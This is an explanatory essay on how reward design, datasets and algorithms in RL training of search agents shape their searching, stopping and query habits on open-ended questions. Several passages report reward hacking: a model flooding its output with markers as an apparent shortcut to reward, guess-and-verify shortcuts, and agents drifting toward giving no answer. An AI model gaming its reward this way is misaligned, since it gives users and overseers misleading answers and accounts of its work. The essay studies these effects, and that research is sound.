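# Does training search assistants on short-answer questions distort how they handle open-ended ones?

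## Short-answer search training and open-ended questions

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and decides when it has enough information to answer. The "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are search agents, and so are a growing number of models with published weights. Developers train many of these open models by reinforcement learning on questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date, because a program can check the answer against a reference. But users also ask for surveys of a field, verdicts on questions that experts dispute, and explanations of events that never happened. Training on short-answer questions may distort how an agent handles these other requests.

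### The loop, on four questions

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in its simplest form. The model writes some reasoning and then either a query or an answer, each between markers that the surrounding program recognises. If the model writes a query, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or runs out of turns. Search-R1 gets three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The agent in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the live web, has a second tool for reading pages, and may take up to ten turns.

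*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, includes one that suits this loop well. It asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". In a sensible run, the agent first reasons that it needs the dead member's name. It searches for the name and reads that the singer, Andrew Wood, died days before the scheduled release. It then searches for Wood's earlier bands and finds Malfunkshun. The agent answers "Malfunkshun" and stops, since a third query could only double-check the answer.

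If the same agent is asked how the Seattle rock scene of the late 1980s reached a national audience, no single page will hold the answer. The agent has to choose its own subquestions (the labels, the clubs, radio, the press), read accounts that weigh them differently, and build an argument from them. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) points out that such a task has more than one possible route and more than one acceptable answer, while a short-answer search succeeds when it finds one fact. Nothing the agent finds shows that it has finished, either. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *DeepSearchQA* about questions that ask for complete lists, where an agent must distinguish "not found yet" from "does not exist". The problem is greater for open-ended questions, which have no list to complete.

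A contested question is one on which informed sources disagree. For example, economists have published serious studies on both sides of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. An agent's first query may well find a reputable study with a clear finding. If the agent reports that finding and stops, it misleads the user even though its answer has a source. It will find the counter-evidence only if it keeps searching after it has found what looks like an answer.

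Some questions assume something that may be false. "Why did Andrew Wood leave Mother Love Bone?" looks like a simple factual question, but Wood never left the band; he died while he was its frontman. A search for his reasons for leaving repeats the mistake. The results will be about Wood and the end of the band, and a fluent model can piece together a reason from them when the user needs a correction.

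These kinds of question overlap. For example, "Why do minimum-wage rises cost jobs?" is both contested and premise-laden. For all of them, no single short string can serve as the reference answer to the question as the user worded it, and "open-ended" has that meaning from here on.

### How developers train the loop

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects complete example runs and trains the model to reproduce them. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write the runs for their open research agent, DR Tulu-8B, and kept about 16,000. On short-answer questions, they discarded every run that ended in a wrong answer. A model can therefore pick up search habits by imitation before any training on rewards, so a habit seen after that training may not have been caused by it.

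In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, including any searches, without an example to copy. A reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the update, so the model learns only from its own reasoning, queries and answers.

An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone. Search-R1 uses exact match, which gives a reward only if the answer string matches the reference string, so a careful search that ends in the wrong name gets no more reward than a wild guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still treats this reward as the field's default. Wan and colleagues list seven other projects whose outcome reward is F1, a score for word overlap between answer and reference that gives partial credit.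 They get better results themselves with an outcome reward based on a second language model's judgment of whether the short answer is correct.

Long reports have no reference string, so developers who train on them use a rubric reward, in which a judge model scores the report against a list of written criteria. In DR Tulu, each criterion has a weight, the judge gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for the minimum-wage question gives weight 2 to reporting studies that find job losses, weight 2 to reporting studies that find none, and weight 1 to explaining why the studies differ. A report that fully meets the first criterion, misses the second and partly meets the third scores (2 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.5. If the developer had instead made this a short-answer question with the reference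 "yes", an agent could have stopped at the first study and received the full reward.

Rubrics do not fully solve the problem. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* that generic criteria are too coarse to distinguish between decent reports, that criteria written by a model may not match what human readers prefer, and that having experts write criteria for every question costs too much. A rubric reward, like a short-answer reward, also depends mostly on the finished text. It encourages wide source coverage (reaching and reporting the relevant range of sources and positions) only if the rubric includes coverage as a criterion.

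### What the question sets contain

Search-R1 trains on a merged set of questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Both datasets have a built-in filter that removes much of what makes a question open-ended.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google. A typical one is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", with the short answer "jet-black". An annotator was given each query with a Wikipedia page, and had to judge the question good or bad before looking at the page. Bad questions were ambiguous or incomprehensible, sought an opinion, or depended on a clear false presupposition. These made up 14% of the training questions. For another 37%, the annotators marked no answer on the page. A further 13%, such as "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", had an answer only in the form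 of a longer passage. The remaining 36% had a short answer or a yes or no.

A developer who needs a reference string can use only that last group. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) narrows the set further in its open version, dropping every answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeping 79,168 of the 307,373 training questions. So people did type opinion-seeking questions and questions that rest on assumptions into Google, but most of them were removed before any agent trained on the set. Their number is hard to estimate because the 14% also includes garbled questions.

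HotpotQA's questions are similar, though they were produced differently. Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions while looking at two Wikipedia paragraphs, and each question had to require both. Because the writers could see the answer, the assumptions in their questions will nearly always be true. In a sample of 100 answers, Yang and colleagues counted 30 people, 13 groups or organisations, 10 places, 9 dates, 8 numbers and only 6 yes-or-no answers.

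BrowseComp, from OpenAI, is much harder and is used mainly as a test. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers of its 1,266 questions started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. They also checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and added conditions if another person could find it within ten minutes. The questions require long, persistent searching but little work afterwards, because, as *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) notes, the answers need no further derivation once found. Unlike users' questions, each one is also guaranteed to have exactly one right answer.

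Developers have a good reason to train on short-answer questions. Gupta and colleagues call the single-answer format a deliberate and effective strategy because it makes grading cheap, automatic and objective, while long answers need human readers or elaborate judge models. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, so the savings are large. But they also argue that the format favours finding one answer over searching thoroughly. This makes it plausible that short-answer training distorts how assistants handle open-ended questions, but Gupta and colleagues were writing about benchmarks and ran no training experiment to test it.

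### Three claims

The suspicion is really a chain of three claims:

1. Short-answer search training rewards some habit, for instance stopping as soon as a source confirms a candidate answer (a specific answer the agent or the user already has in mind).
2. The agent keeps the habit when the question is of another kind.
3. On that other kind of question, the habit makes the answer worse.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. An outcome reward contains no bonus for stopping early, and Jin and colleagues saw their agent search more often as training went on, so the claim that the reward favours early stopping needs an argument. A habit that training does reward may not carry over to open-ended questions, because a request for a report looks very different from a trivia question and a model may respond to the difference. Or the habit may carry over and do no damage, since ten queries for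 one fact each could together cover a subject well.

Finding that an agent stops too early on contested questions does not show what caused the behaviour. The original model may have stopped early before it was trained to search, or it may have learned to do so from the example runs used in fine-tuning. The prompt could also be the cause, since Search-R1's tells the model to answer "without detailed illustrations". Attributing the behaviour to search training requires comparing the trained model with the same model before that training.

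### Distortion and shortfall

The claim that short-answer training is bad for open-ended questions can mean two things. It can mean distortion, where the model handles such questions worse than it did before the training. It can also mean shortfall, where the model handles them worse than it would have if the developer had trained it on open-ended tasks, though perhaps no worse than before.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on short-answer questions and another on open-ended tasks, then gives both the same open-ended test, marked out of 100. The short-answer copy scores 55 and the other scores 70. The 15-point gap doesn't show whether short-answer training lowered the model's score. To find out, the developer also needs the original model's score on the test, with the same search tools and prompt.

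| | Original model | After short-answer training | After open-ended training | Shortfall | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 55 | 70 | 15 | none (gain of 5) |
| Case B | 62 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 7 |

In case A, short-answer training helped a little, but open-ended training would have helped more, so the developer can fix this by adding open-ended tasks. In case B, short-answer training did harm, so the developer has to find out what it breaks and whether later training repairs it.

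Average scores can also hide a distortion. Suppose a model learns to use its search tool properly and gains ten points on research questions, but loses five on questions that contain an assumption because it now searches for whatever the user assumed. Its overall score still rises, so each kind of question needs a separate score.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning that uses an automatic correctness check with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, a network that grades answers by quality. On open-ended tasks, the models trained with the correctness check plateaued whatever prompts they practised on, and further gains required the reward model. This is a shortfall relative to training with the reward model, and does not imply that their performance declined. These models wrote single replies without tools, so the finding applies to search agents only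 by analogy. DR Tulu's claim that short-answer training "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks" also describes a shortfall, as worded.

Outsiders can seldom run this comparison on the assistants that most people use, because developers rarely disclose how they trained them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, found them most opaque about their training data and training compute. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The index covers models in general rather than search training, but there is little reason to expect companies to be more open about search. Most direct evidence therefore comes from open models, where outsiders can see the questions and the reward and sometimes rerun the training. These models are small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters in Search-R1's main experiments and 8 billion in DR Tulu,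 and a commercial assistant has probably been through many other kinds of training as well. An effect in the open models is a reason to look for it in commercial ones, but it doesn't show that the effect exists there.

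## What a short-answer reward teaches a search agent

Search-R1 dates from March 2025 and newer agents have overtaken it, but it is still a good case for studying which habits a short-answer reward encourages. Jin and colleagues published the whole recipe, and the reward is simple. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, without the small bonus for correct formatting that many other projects add.

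### From a score to a changed model

In each training step, the algorithm turns the scores from a batch of runs into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each run did than expected. It then makes the choices in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Jin and colleagues repeated this step 500 times.

*Search-R1* tried two ways of calculating the advantage. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *ReSearch* (2025), another early search agent, also uses. The model attempts the same question several times (five in *Search-R1*), and the average score of these attempts serves as the expected score. The usual formula subtracts this average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

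Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Mother Love Bone question and six end in the correct answer, "Malfunkshun". The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58, and each wrong run gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. A correct run gets 0.58 whether the model read one page, checked a second source, or guessed from memory without searching. The advantage also applies to everything the model wrote during the run, so a pointless query in a correct run becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

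If all eight runs are right or all eight are wrong, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training can still encourage checking, but only where checking changes the result. Suppose four of the eight runs check a second source. If three runs in each half are right, both halves have an average advantage of zero, and checking stays about as common as it was. If all four checking runs are right and only two of the others are, the checking runs average +0.58 and the others −0.58, so checking becomes more common. On a question that the first good page settles, checking will rarely change the result.

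Search-R1's default algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its expected score from a second network, the critic, which predicts the final score from the run so far. Under Jin and colleagues' settings, late rewards count as much as early ones, and the advantage at any point is the final score minus the critic's prediction there. Once the agent has read a page that names Malfunkshun, a good critic might predict 0.9. If the run ends in the right answer, everything the agent writes after reading that page gets an advantage of about 0.1, whether or not it searches again.

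Because credit goes to the whole run, training can also reinforce behavior that only happened to accompany a correct answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt Search-R1 and varied its parts one at a time. The original prompt tells the model to reason between special markers after every search. With that prompt, training tended to collapse as the model filled its output with markers. In the ten steps before one collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. They suggest the model had found a false shortcut to reward. The correlation doesn't prove this, but the explanation fits the way the algorithm assigns credit. A prompt that asked for no explicit reasoning avoided the collapse and raised average accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422.

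### When another search is worthwhile

An agent that has a candidate answer can give it now or search again. Let *p* be the probability that its present answer matches the reference, *p′* the expected probability after one more search, and *c* the cost of that search in units of reward. To maximise its reward, the agent should search again only if

*p′* − *p* > *c*.

Suppose each search subtracts 0.02 from the reward. Early in the Mother Love Bone run, the agent doesn't know who died, and a search might raise the probability of a match from 0.10 to 0.60, which would justify even a large penalty. After the agent has read about Malfunkshun, a second source might raise the probability only from 0.95 to 0.96, so the agent should stop.

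Neither probability measures how well the agent has covered the subject. If the reference answer to the minimum-wage question is "yes", a search that found the best studies on the other side would greatly improve a user's understanding. But it would not raise the probability of a match, and it might lower it by reducing the agent's confidence in "yes".

This rule may not teach agents to stop early, because *c* is zero in many set-ups. Search-R1 deducts nothing for a search, and its prompt allows the model to search as many times as it wants. Wan and colleagues likewise give their agent no reward or penalty until the run ends. An agent that checks two more sources and still gives the right answer scores the same as one that stopped at once. The reward alone therefore doesn't penalize extra checking, and the amount of checking depends on other parts of the training.

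Xu and colleagues' experiments show how large the influence of those other parts can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three algorithms, keeping the questions, the prompt and the exact-match reward the same. On questions that need only one fact, the results were:

| Algorithm | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.96 | 0.520 |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 0.512 |
| REINFORCE, an older method with neither a critic nor a group average | 1.02 | 0.520 |

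The PPO agent made a second search that brought almost no gain, and the reward did not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, which they think fails to identify redundant searches. Jin and colleagues also used PPO in the run where they measured a rise in searching during Search-R1's training, so some of that rise may come from the algorithm rather than from any benefit of searching more. When Xu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model, all three algorithms produced an agent that searched exactly once, even on questions that needed several steps.

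The extra searches may not be real checks either. Jin and colleagues show a run in which the agent had to find the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. It identified Britney Spears, found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then searched for McComb's location before answering. They describe the third search as self-verification, but a page about the town could hardly have shown that Spears was born somewhere else.

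Another search can also make *p′* lower than *p*, because a language model may be misled by a useless page that an ideal reasoner could ignore. Search-R1 reached an average accuracy of 0.431 when each query returned three passages and 0.400 when it returned five. Jin and colleagues suspect that the additional passages were mostly noise, and that a model trained on noisy results may learn to make less use of what it retrieves.

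### Where the pressure to stop comes from

Even if a developer doesn't penalize searching, a limit on the length of a run can act as a penalty. Search-R1 allows four actions, including the answer, so an agent that searches four times can't answer and scores zero. The run about the perfume used all four actions, with three searches and an answer. On a question that needs two searches, the agent has one extra. If it uses that search to double-check the first step, it can't use it to repair a failed second step.

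Besides their ten-turn limit, Wan and colleagues cap each run at about 32,000 tokens of text. A run that reaches either limit without an answer scores zero. Suppose the agent has a candidate answer with a 90% chance of matching, and there is a 3% chance that the next page will overflow the token limit. Reading the page is worthwhile only if, when it fits, it raises the chance of a match above about 92.8% (0.90 ÷ 0.97). The risk of overflow grows as the run gets longer, so the pressure to stop is greatest in long searches.

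More subtly, the version of GRPO that Jin and colleagues give reinforces the choices in short successful runs more strongly than those in long ones, because it divides each run's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote. With an advantage of 0.58, each token gets a push of 0.0058 in a correct run of 100 tokens, but only 0.0029 in a correct run of 200. The effect is reversed in failed runs, where a long failure is discouraged less per token than a short one. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Wan and colleagues got better results from an algorithm without the division, but they traced the improvement to another difference between the two algorithms.

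Finally, a developer who pays a search company for each query has a reason to deduct some reward for each one. The stopping rule then applies as written. With a deduction of 0.02, an agent maximizing its reward would skip any check that raises its chance of a correct answer by less than two percentage points.

### Guesses, refusals and false premises

A language model often has a candidate answer in memory before it searches. Suppose this guess is right half the time, a single search reliably shows whether it is, and a step-by-step search succeeds 70% of the time whether or not the guess was right. An agent that only searches step by step succeeds with probability 0.70. An agent that tests its guess first, and searches step by step only if the guess is wrong, succeeds with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.85, provided it has enough turns. An outcome reward therefore favours testing the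 guess first.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a similar strategy in exam problems from mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one problem, a model had to identify a salt of the metal thallium. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the metal made up the stated 81% of the compound's mass, and answered correctly. It never worked out the figures for the rival compounds, which it was supposed to rule out. Using a panel of models as judges, Ren and colleagues found this and related shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test.

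Ren and colleagues conjecture that models take shortcuts because of how they are rewarded. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing and verifying is a rational policy, because it has some chance of success and giving up has none. The reward is also the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by trial. The researchers don't claim causality, and they name a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Their measurements don't settle the question. The rate of shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three successive GPT versions but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the researchers had no access to the training behind those changes.

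We can also infer little about search agents from their rates, because looking up a remembered candidate is a legitimate method for such agents. Ren and colleagues advise against using their audit on subjects where retrieval is the intended strategy. But the argument about the reward still applies to search agents, and it suggests a specific danger.

On a typical training question, a confirmation is strong evidence. If a search supports a right candidate answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, a candidate with a 50% chance of being right rises to 95% after one supportive result. On the minimum-wage question, a search for studies that find job losses will succeed, and so will a search for studies that find no job losses. A supportive result is therefore almost worthless as evidence for either side. An agent that treats it like a confirmation on a trivia question will stop searching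 with far too much confidence in its answer.

Nearly every question in Search-R1's training set has a true premise and a reference answer, so a run that replies "the question is mistaken" scores zero. In the group of eight with six right answers, such a run gets an advantage of −1.73, like any other wrong run. An honest "I don't know" also scores zero, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05.

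It is hard to predict from the reward how much this weakens an agent's willingness to correct a user. Training can only discourage what the model tries, so if the model never objected to trivia questions before training, there are no objections to discourage. Objecting to one of these questions would also usually be a mistake, so a model could learn to stop making bad objections and keep making good ones. It is clearer that the agent gets no practice in recognising a false premise during a search.

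### How the choice of reward changes the agent

F1, the word-overlap score that many projects use instead of exact match, is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Xu and colleagues compared the two rewards with a third, F1+, which deducts 0.1 from the F1 score if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. The three rewards score the possible endings of the Mother Love Bone run as follows. (Green River was the former band of other members, so it is a wrong answer here.)

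| Ending of the run | Exact match | F1 | F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malfunkshun", after searching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Malfunkshun", from memory | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "Malfunkshun or Green River", after searching | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Green River", after searching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer, after searching | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

F1 gives partial credit for hedging, which may be why the F1-trained agent gave slightly longer answers, averaging 2.85 tokens against 2.42 with exact match. The larger difference was in stability. During F1 training, the agent's score sometimes dropped sharply because it stopped giving answers, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer held fairly steady. Xu and colleagues explain that not answering and answering wrongly both score zero, so the model drifts towards not answering, which is easier. This can't be the full explanation, since exact match also scores both as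 zero and its training was more stable.

The collapse also counts against the conjecture that final-answer rewards produce guessing. Under F1, a guess has a higher expected score than no answer, yet training led the agent to give no answer. A training algorithm may not find the policy that would score best under its reward.

The two small deductions in F1+ fixed the problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match accuracy was 0.391 after F1 training, 0.422 after exact-match training and 0.429 after F1+ training. Xu and colleagues then combined F1+ with REINFORCE and their shorter prompt in an agent called Search-R1++, which reached 0.442. F1+ encourages an agent to search at least once and always give some answer. It adds no reason to search again, and it scores declining to answer slightly below a wrong answer.

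### Training questions that resist shortcuts

The argument so far depends on how easily a question gives up its answer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, examine questions that look as if they need a long search but don't. Imagine a question that asks for a band founded by two brothers on Bainbridge Island whose singer died in 1990. It has several clues, and Deng and colleagues' classification gives four ways around them:

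- **Evidence co-coverage:** one page about the band may confirm every clue.
- **Single-clue selectivity:** the island alone may leave only a handful of bands.
- **Exposed constants:** the agent can type "Bainbridge Island" straight into a search engine without having to discover the name first.
- **Prior-knowledge binding:** the model may remember Malfunkshun and name it before it has found any evidence.

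Their method for writing questions, FORT, tries to block each route. It starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page, and gathers facts about them from different kinds of sources. It hides the names of intermediate people and places and replaces exact values with vaguer true descriptions, so "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then attempts each draft, and the system revises drafts that the agent solves too easily. When Deng and colleagues removed these controls one after another, the test agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the average number of retrieval calls in its successful runs fell from 92.3 to 30.7.

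They also recorded when the right answer first appeared, either in the search results or in the agent's own text. In OpenSeeker, an existing set of training questions, successful runs took 50.2 retrieval calls on average, but the answer appeared after only 2.5 rounds. Much of the searching probably came after that. This is evidence that search agents don't always stop at the first candidate, though the agent may not have recognised the answer when it first appeared.

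To test whether such questions make better training material, Deng and colleagues built four sets of 3,000 example runs, trained the same model on each, and tested the resulting agents on BrowseComp. Three sets came from existing question collections, averaging 30, 65 and 100 retrieval calls per run, and their agents scored 55.7, 59.7 and 60.7. The fourth set used FORT questions, also averaging 100 calls, and its agent scored 63.9. Longer example runs helped, and runs in which the answer stayed hidden for longer helped further. But they trained the agents by imitation, without a reward, so the result supports predictions about rewards only indirectly. BrowseComp is also a short-answer test, so a higher score on it need not mean better research reports.

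### What the reward predicts

If the training questions are easy, the probability of a match stops rising after one or two searches. If searches are penalized or the limits are tight, the agent should learn to stop there. If there is no penalty, the reward doesn't determine what the agent does next, and its behaviour will depend on the algorithm, the prompt and the original model's tendencies. Finding out how often real agents stop too soon therefore requires measurement.

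Hard questions lead to the opposite prediction. If a question needs six searches in a row, an agent that gives up after five scores no more than one that gives up after the first. If one run in a group of eight persists and succeeds, the group's average is 0.125, and the successful run gets an advantage of 2.65 while each of the others gets −0.38. The update strongly reinforces whatever the successful run did, including its persistence. Training on hard questions with few shortcuts should therefore produce an agent that searches for longer, and if that habit carries over to open-ended questions, it could improve those answers too.

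But the agent learns to persist in searching for one item that fits the clues. Once it has found that item, the reward gives it no further reason to look for sources that disagree. On the minimum-wage question, a persistent agent could read ten studies and still report only one side if it kept looking for better support for the answer it already had.

A rubric reward that gives credit for coverage could change this, because the agent would then be trained to maximise its expected rubric score instead of the probability of matching the reference answer. In the example rubric for the minimum-wage question, reporting the studies that find no job losses earns 2 of the 5 points. If an agent has found only studies that do find losses, a search that turns up the others can raise its reward by up to 0.4. Under a short-answer reward with the reference "yes", the same search would add nothing.

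## How search agents write queries and which sources they reach

If agents trained on short answers keep looking for one fact when a question is contested, their queries, the sources they reach and the balance of their answers should show it. Several research groups have recently published evidence that can help check this, including millions of logged queries and audits of commercial assistants.

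### Two searches for one question

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and two agents send four queries each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimum wage increase job losses | minimum wage employment effects research review |
| 2 | minimum wage job losses fast food restaurants | studies finding no job losses after minimum wage increase |
| 3 | minimum wage job losses fast food restaurants California 2024 | studies finding job losses after minimum wage increase |
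| 4 | how many fast food jobs did California lose after minimum wage increase | why do minimum wage studies disagree |

Before it searches, Agent A already has a candidate answer, that raising the minimum wage costs jobs. It uses each query to look for a single fact or to test that answer. It would find a study showing no job losses only if the search engine happened to return one. Agent B starts with an overview, searches for each side separately, and then searches for why the studies differ.

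You couldn't tell the two agents apart from a single query, because B's second and third queries are about as narrow as A's, and A's first query would be a reasonable start to a balanced search. Each agent's queries should be judged together, by whether any of them is likely to turn up counter-evidence. A's sequence would be better if the user had asked how many fast-food jobs California lost, since adding a place and a date is the normal way to find a figure.

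### How queries change during a search

The largest collection of agents' queries comes from DeepResearchGym, a search service for people who build and study search agents. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests the service received between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, each a run of related queries from one internet address with no gap longer than ten minutes. Nearly half the sessions contained only one query.

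From the sessions with two to ten queries, they took a sample of about 113,000 and had a language model label each session's intent. The model also labelled every step from one query to the next. A step could narrow the query, as A's second query does, or broaden it. It could move to another aspect of the topic, as B does between its second and third queries, or it could nearly repeat the previous query. The steps divided as follows:

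| Step to the next query | Fact-seeking sessions | How-to sessions | Reasoning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 21.1% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Broader | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| Another aspect | 36.1% | 39.0% | 47.6% |
| Near-repeat | 33.7% | 22.9% | 18.2% |

Agents rarely broadened a query, and when they did, they narrowed it again on the next step nearly half the time. Ning and colleagues call this a "drill-down" bias. In fact-seeking sessions, near-repeats of the previous query became more common as the search went on, reaching 42.7% by the ninth step. The documents retrieved before and after a near-repeat overlapped by 78% on average, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect.

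In the table, agents explored more and repeated themselves less in reasoning sessions, which seems to count against a fixed habit. But the log contains only queries, not users' prompts, so the labelling model had to infer each session's intent from the queries. If a user asked about the minimum wage and the agent sent A's four queries, the model would probably label the session as fact-seeking. The reasoning column could therefore be missing the sessions where an answer-shaped habit was strongest. An agent can also move to another aspect of a topic without looking for disagreement, as Agent A would if it moved from restaurants to shops but still looked only for job losses.

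The same problem affects the finding that 89% of the labelled sessions were fact-seeking, and the choice of service may affect it too. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of almost 26,000 each, so much of the traffic was probably experimental. Ning and colleagues compared a million of the queries with four well-known test sets and found that fewer than 0.4% were similar. Those four didn't include Natural Questions or HotpotQA, so the log may well contain queries from agents in the middle of short-answer training.

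### Where new search terms come from

An agent that learns from its reading should pick up new search terms along the way. To measure this, Ning and colleagues defined a *context-driven term adoption rate*. They took the words in a query that weren't in the previous one, ignoring common words such as "the", and calculated

adoption rate = (new words that appear in the results so far) / (all new words).

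Agent A's second query adds "fast", "food" and "restaurants". If "fast" and "food" appear in the results of its first query but "restaurants" does not, the rate is 2/3.

On average, 54% of new query terms appeared in the results of earlier searches, and 49% in those of the latest search alone. The rate was 78% for steps that narrowed the query, 70% for moves to another aspect, 53% for broader queries and 21% for near-repeats. A query that adds no words scores zero by definition, so near-repeats lower the average, which is about 70% without them.

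If agents do take their terms from what they have read, the first results strongly influence the rest of the search. If the first page of results covers both sides of the minimum-wage debate, the agent can pick up the vocabulary of both. If it covers only job losses, the later queries are likely to be about job losses too. The adoption rate doesn't distinguish these cases, since it could be high in both. Ning and colleagues also warn that finding a word in the results doesn't prove that the agent took it from there. The user may have typed it in the original prompt, which the log doesn't contain.

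Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, did have the prompts, and found that search results played a smaller role. In ChatGPT and Claude, most new query terms came from the conversation with the user, even in later rounds of searching, and earlier results contributed little. Grok drew on its results more. Some of the 54% may therefore come from the user's own words, and a user who mentions only job losses may get queries about job losses for that reason alone.

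### Short-answer agents on open-ended questions

Unlike Ning and colleagues, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) know which models sent the queries they studied, because they ran the agents themselves for *A Picture of Agentic Search*. They used two sizes of Search-R1 and a similar agent called AutoRefine, which extracts the useful information from its results after each search. All three had been trained with reinforcement learning on short-answer questions, including HotpotQA's. Pezzuti and colleagues gave them 7,405 HotpotQA questions from outside the training set, 101,093 factual questions from MS MARCO (a collection of queries to Microsoft's Bing) and 96,448 open-ended questions from Researchy Questions.

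The agents didn't consistently search less on open-ended questions. The larger Search-R1 made about 3.0 searches per answer on HotpotQA and 3.1 on Researchy Questions. AutoRefine made 1.0 and 0.4, and the smaller Search-R1 hardly searched on either set.

Pezzuti and colleagues measured how similar the queries for one question were by dividing the number of words two queries share by the number of distinct words across both. The similarity was 35% on HotpotQA and 83% on Researchy Questions. For example, "minimum wage effect on youth employment" and the same query without "youth" are 83% similar, because they share five of six distinct words. When the agents searched more than once for an open-ended question, they mostly reworded the same query, whereas Agent B would have split the question into parts.

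This is the most direct sign in the query studies that agents trained on short answers search open-ended questions poorly, but it doesn't show that the training caused the problem, because Pezzuti and colleagues didn't test the original models. A HotpotQA question contains the steps needed to answer it, as in the Mother Love Bone example, so the searches for those steps naturally use different words. Researchy Questions average fewer than eight words and leave the agent to work out the steps, which the original models may have done just as badly.

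The agents also repeated earlier queries more often on questions from outside their training domain. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the agents' learned strategies may generalise poorly, and that the agents repeat old queries when those strategies fail. But they also count MS MARCO, whose questions are factual, as outside the domain, so the repetition may be a reaction to unfamiliar questions of any kind. It was also fairly rare on Researchy Questions, where agents repeated exact queries at a rate of 5%, compared with 12% for human users within a session.

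### What commercial assistants search for

Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations with commercial assistants, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts were longer than 20 words, but almost all the assistants' queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words. To shorten a prompt this much, the assistant has to decide what the question is about. It might turn a paragraph of doubts about the minimum wage into either A's first query or B's.

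Amani and colleagues had a language model score how specific each query was about time, place and named people or things. The queries became more specific from one round to the next. Agent A's third query, for example, adds a state and a year. To calculate how often specificity rose, they scored each step 1 if the new query was more specific and 0 otherwise. A broader query therefore counts the same as no change, so this calculation can't show how often an assistant reconsidered its approach.

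Many of the searches in the donated conversations were also on everyday topics. The assistants were most likely to search when asked about subjects such as travel, weather, shopping and events, where users need an exact date or place. Most of the trend towards specific queries may therefore be good practice. It would be worrying if the trend also appeared on contested questions, but Amani and colleagues didn't analyse those separately.

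The number of queries also limits what an agent can find. When they searched, Grok sent an average of 4.6 queries per prompt, ChatGPT 3.1, DeepSeek 2.6 and Claude 1.8. With two queries, an agent can look for evidence on each side of the minimum-wage debate, but it has none left to find out why the studies disagree.

### Which sources the search engine returns

Even a balanced set of queries will reach a narrow range of sources if the search engine favours some websites. The engines behind the four assistants strongly favour some. In the donated conversations, the ten most frequent websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube ranked highly for ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, but neither appeared in Claude's results. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only on DeepSeek.

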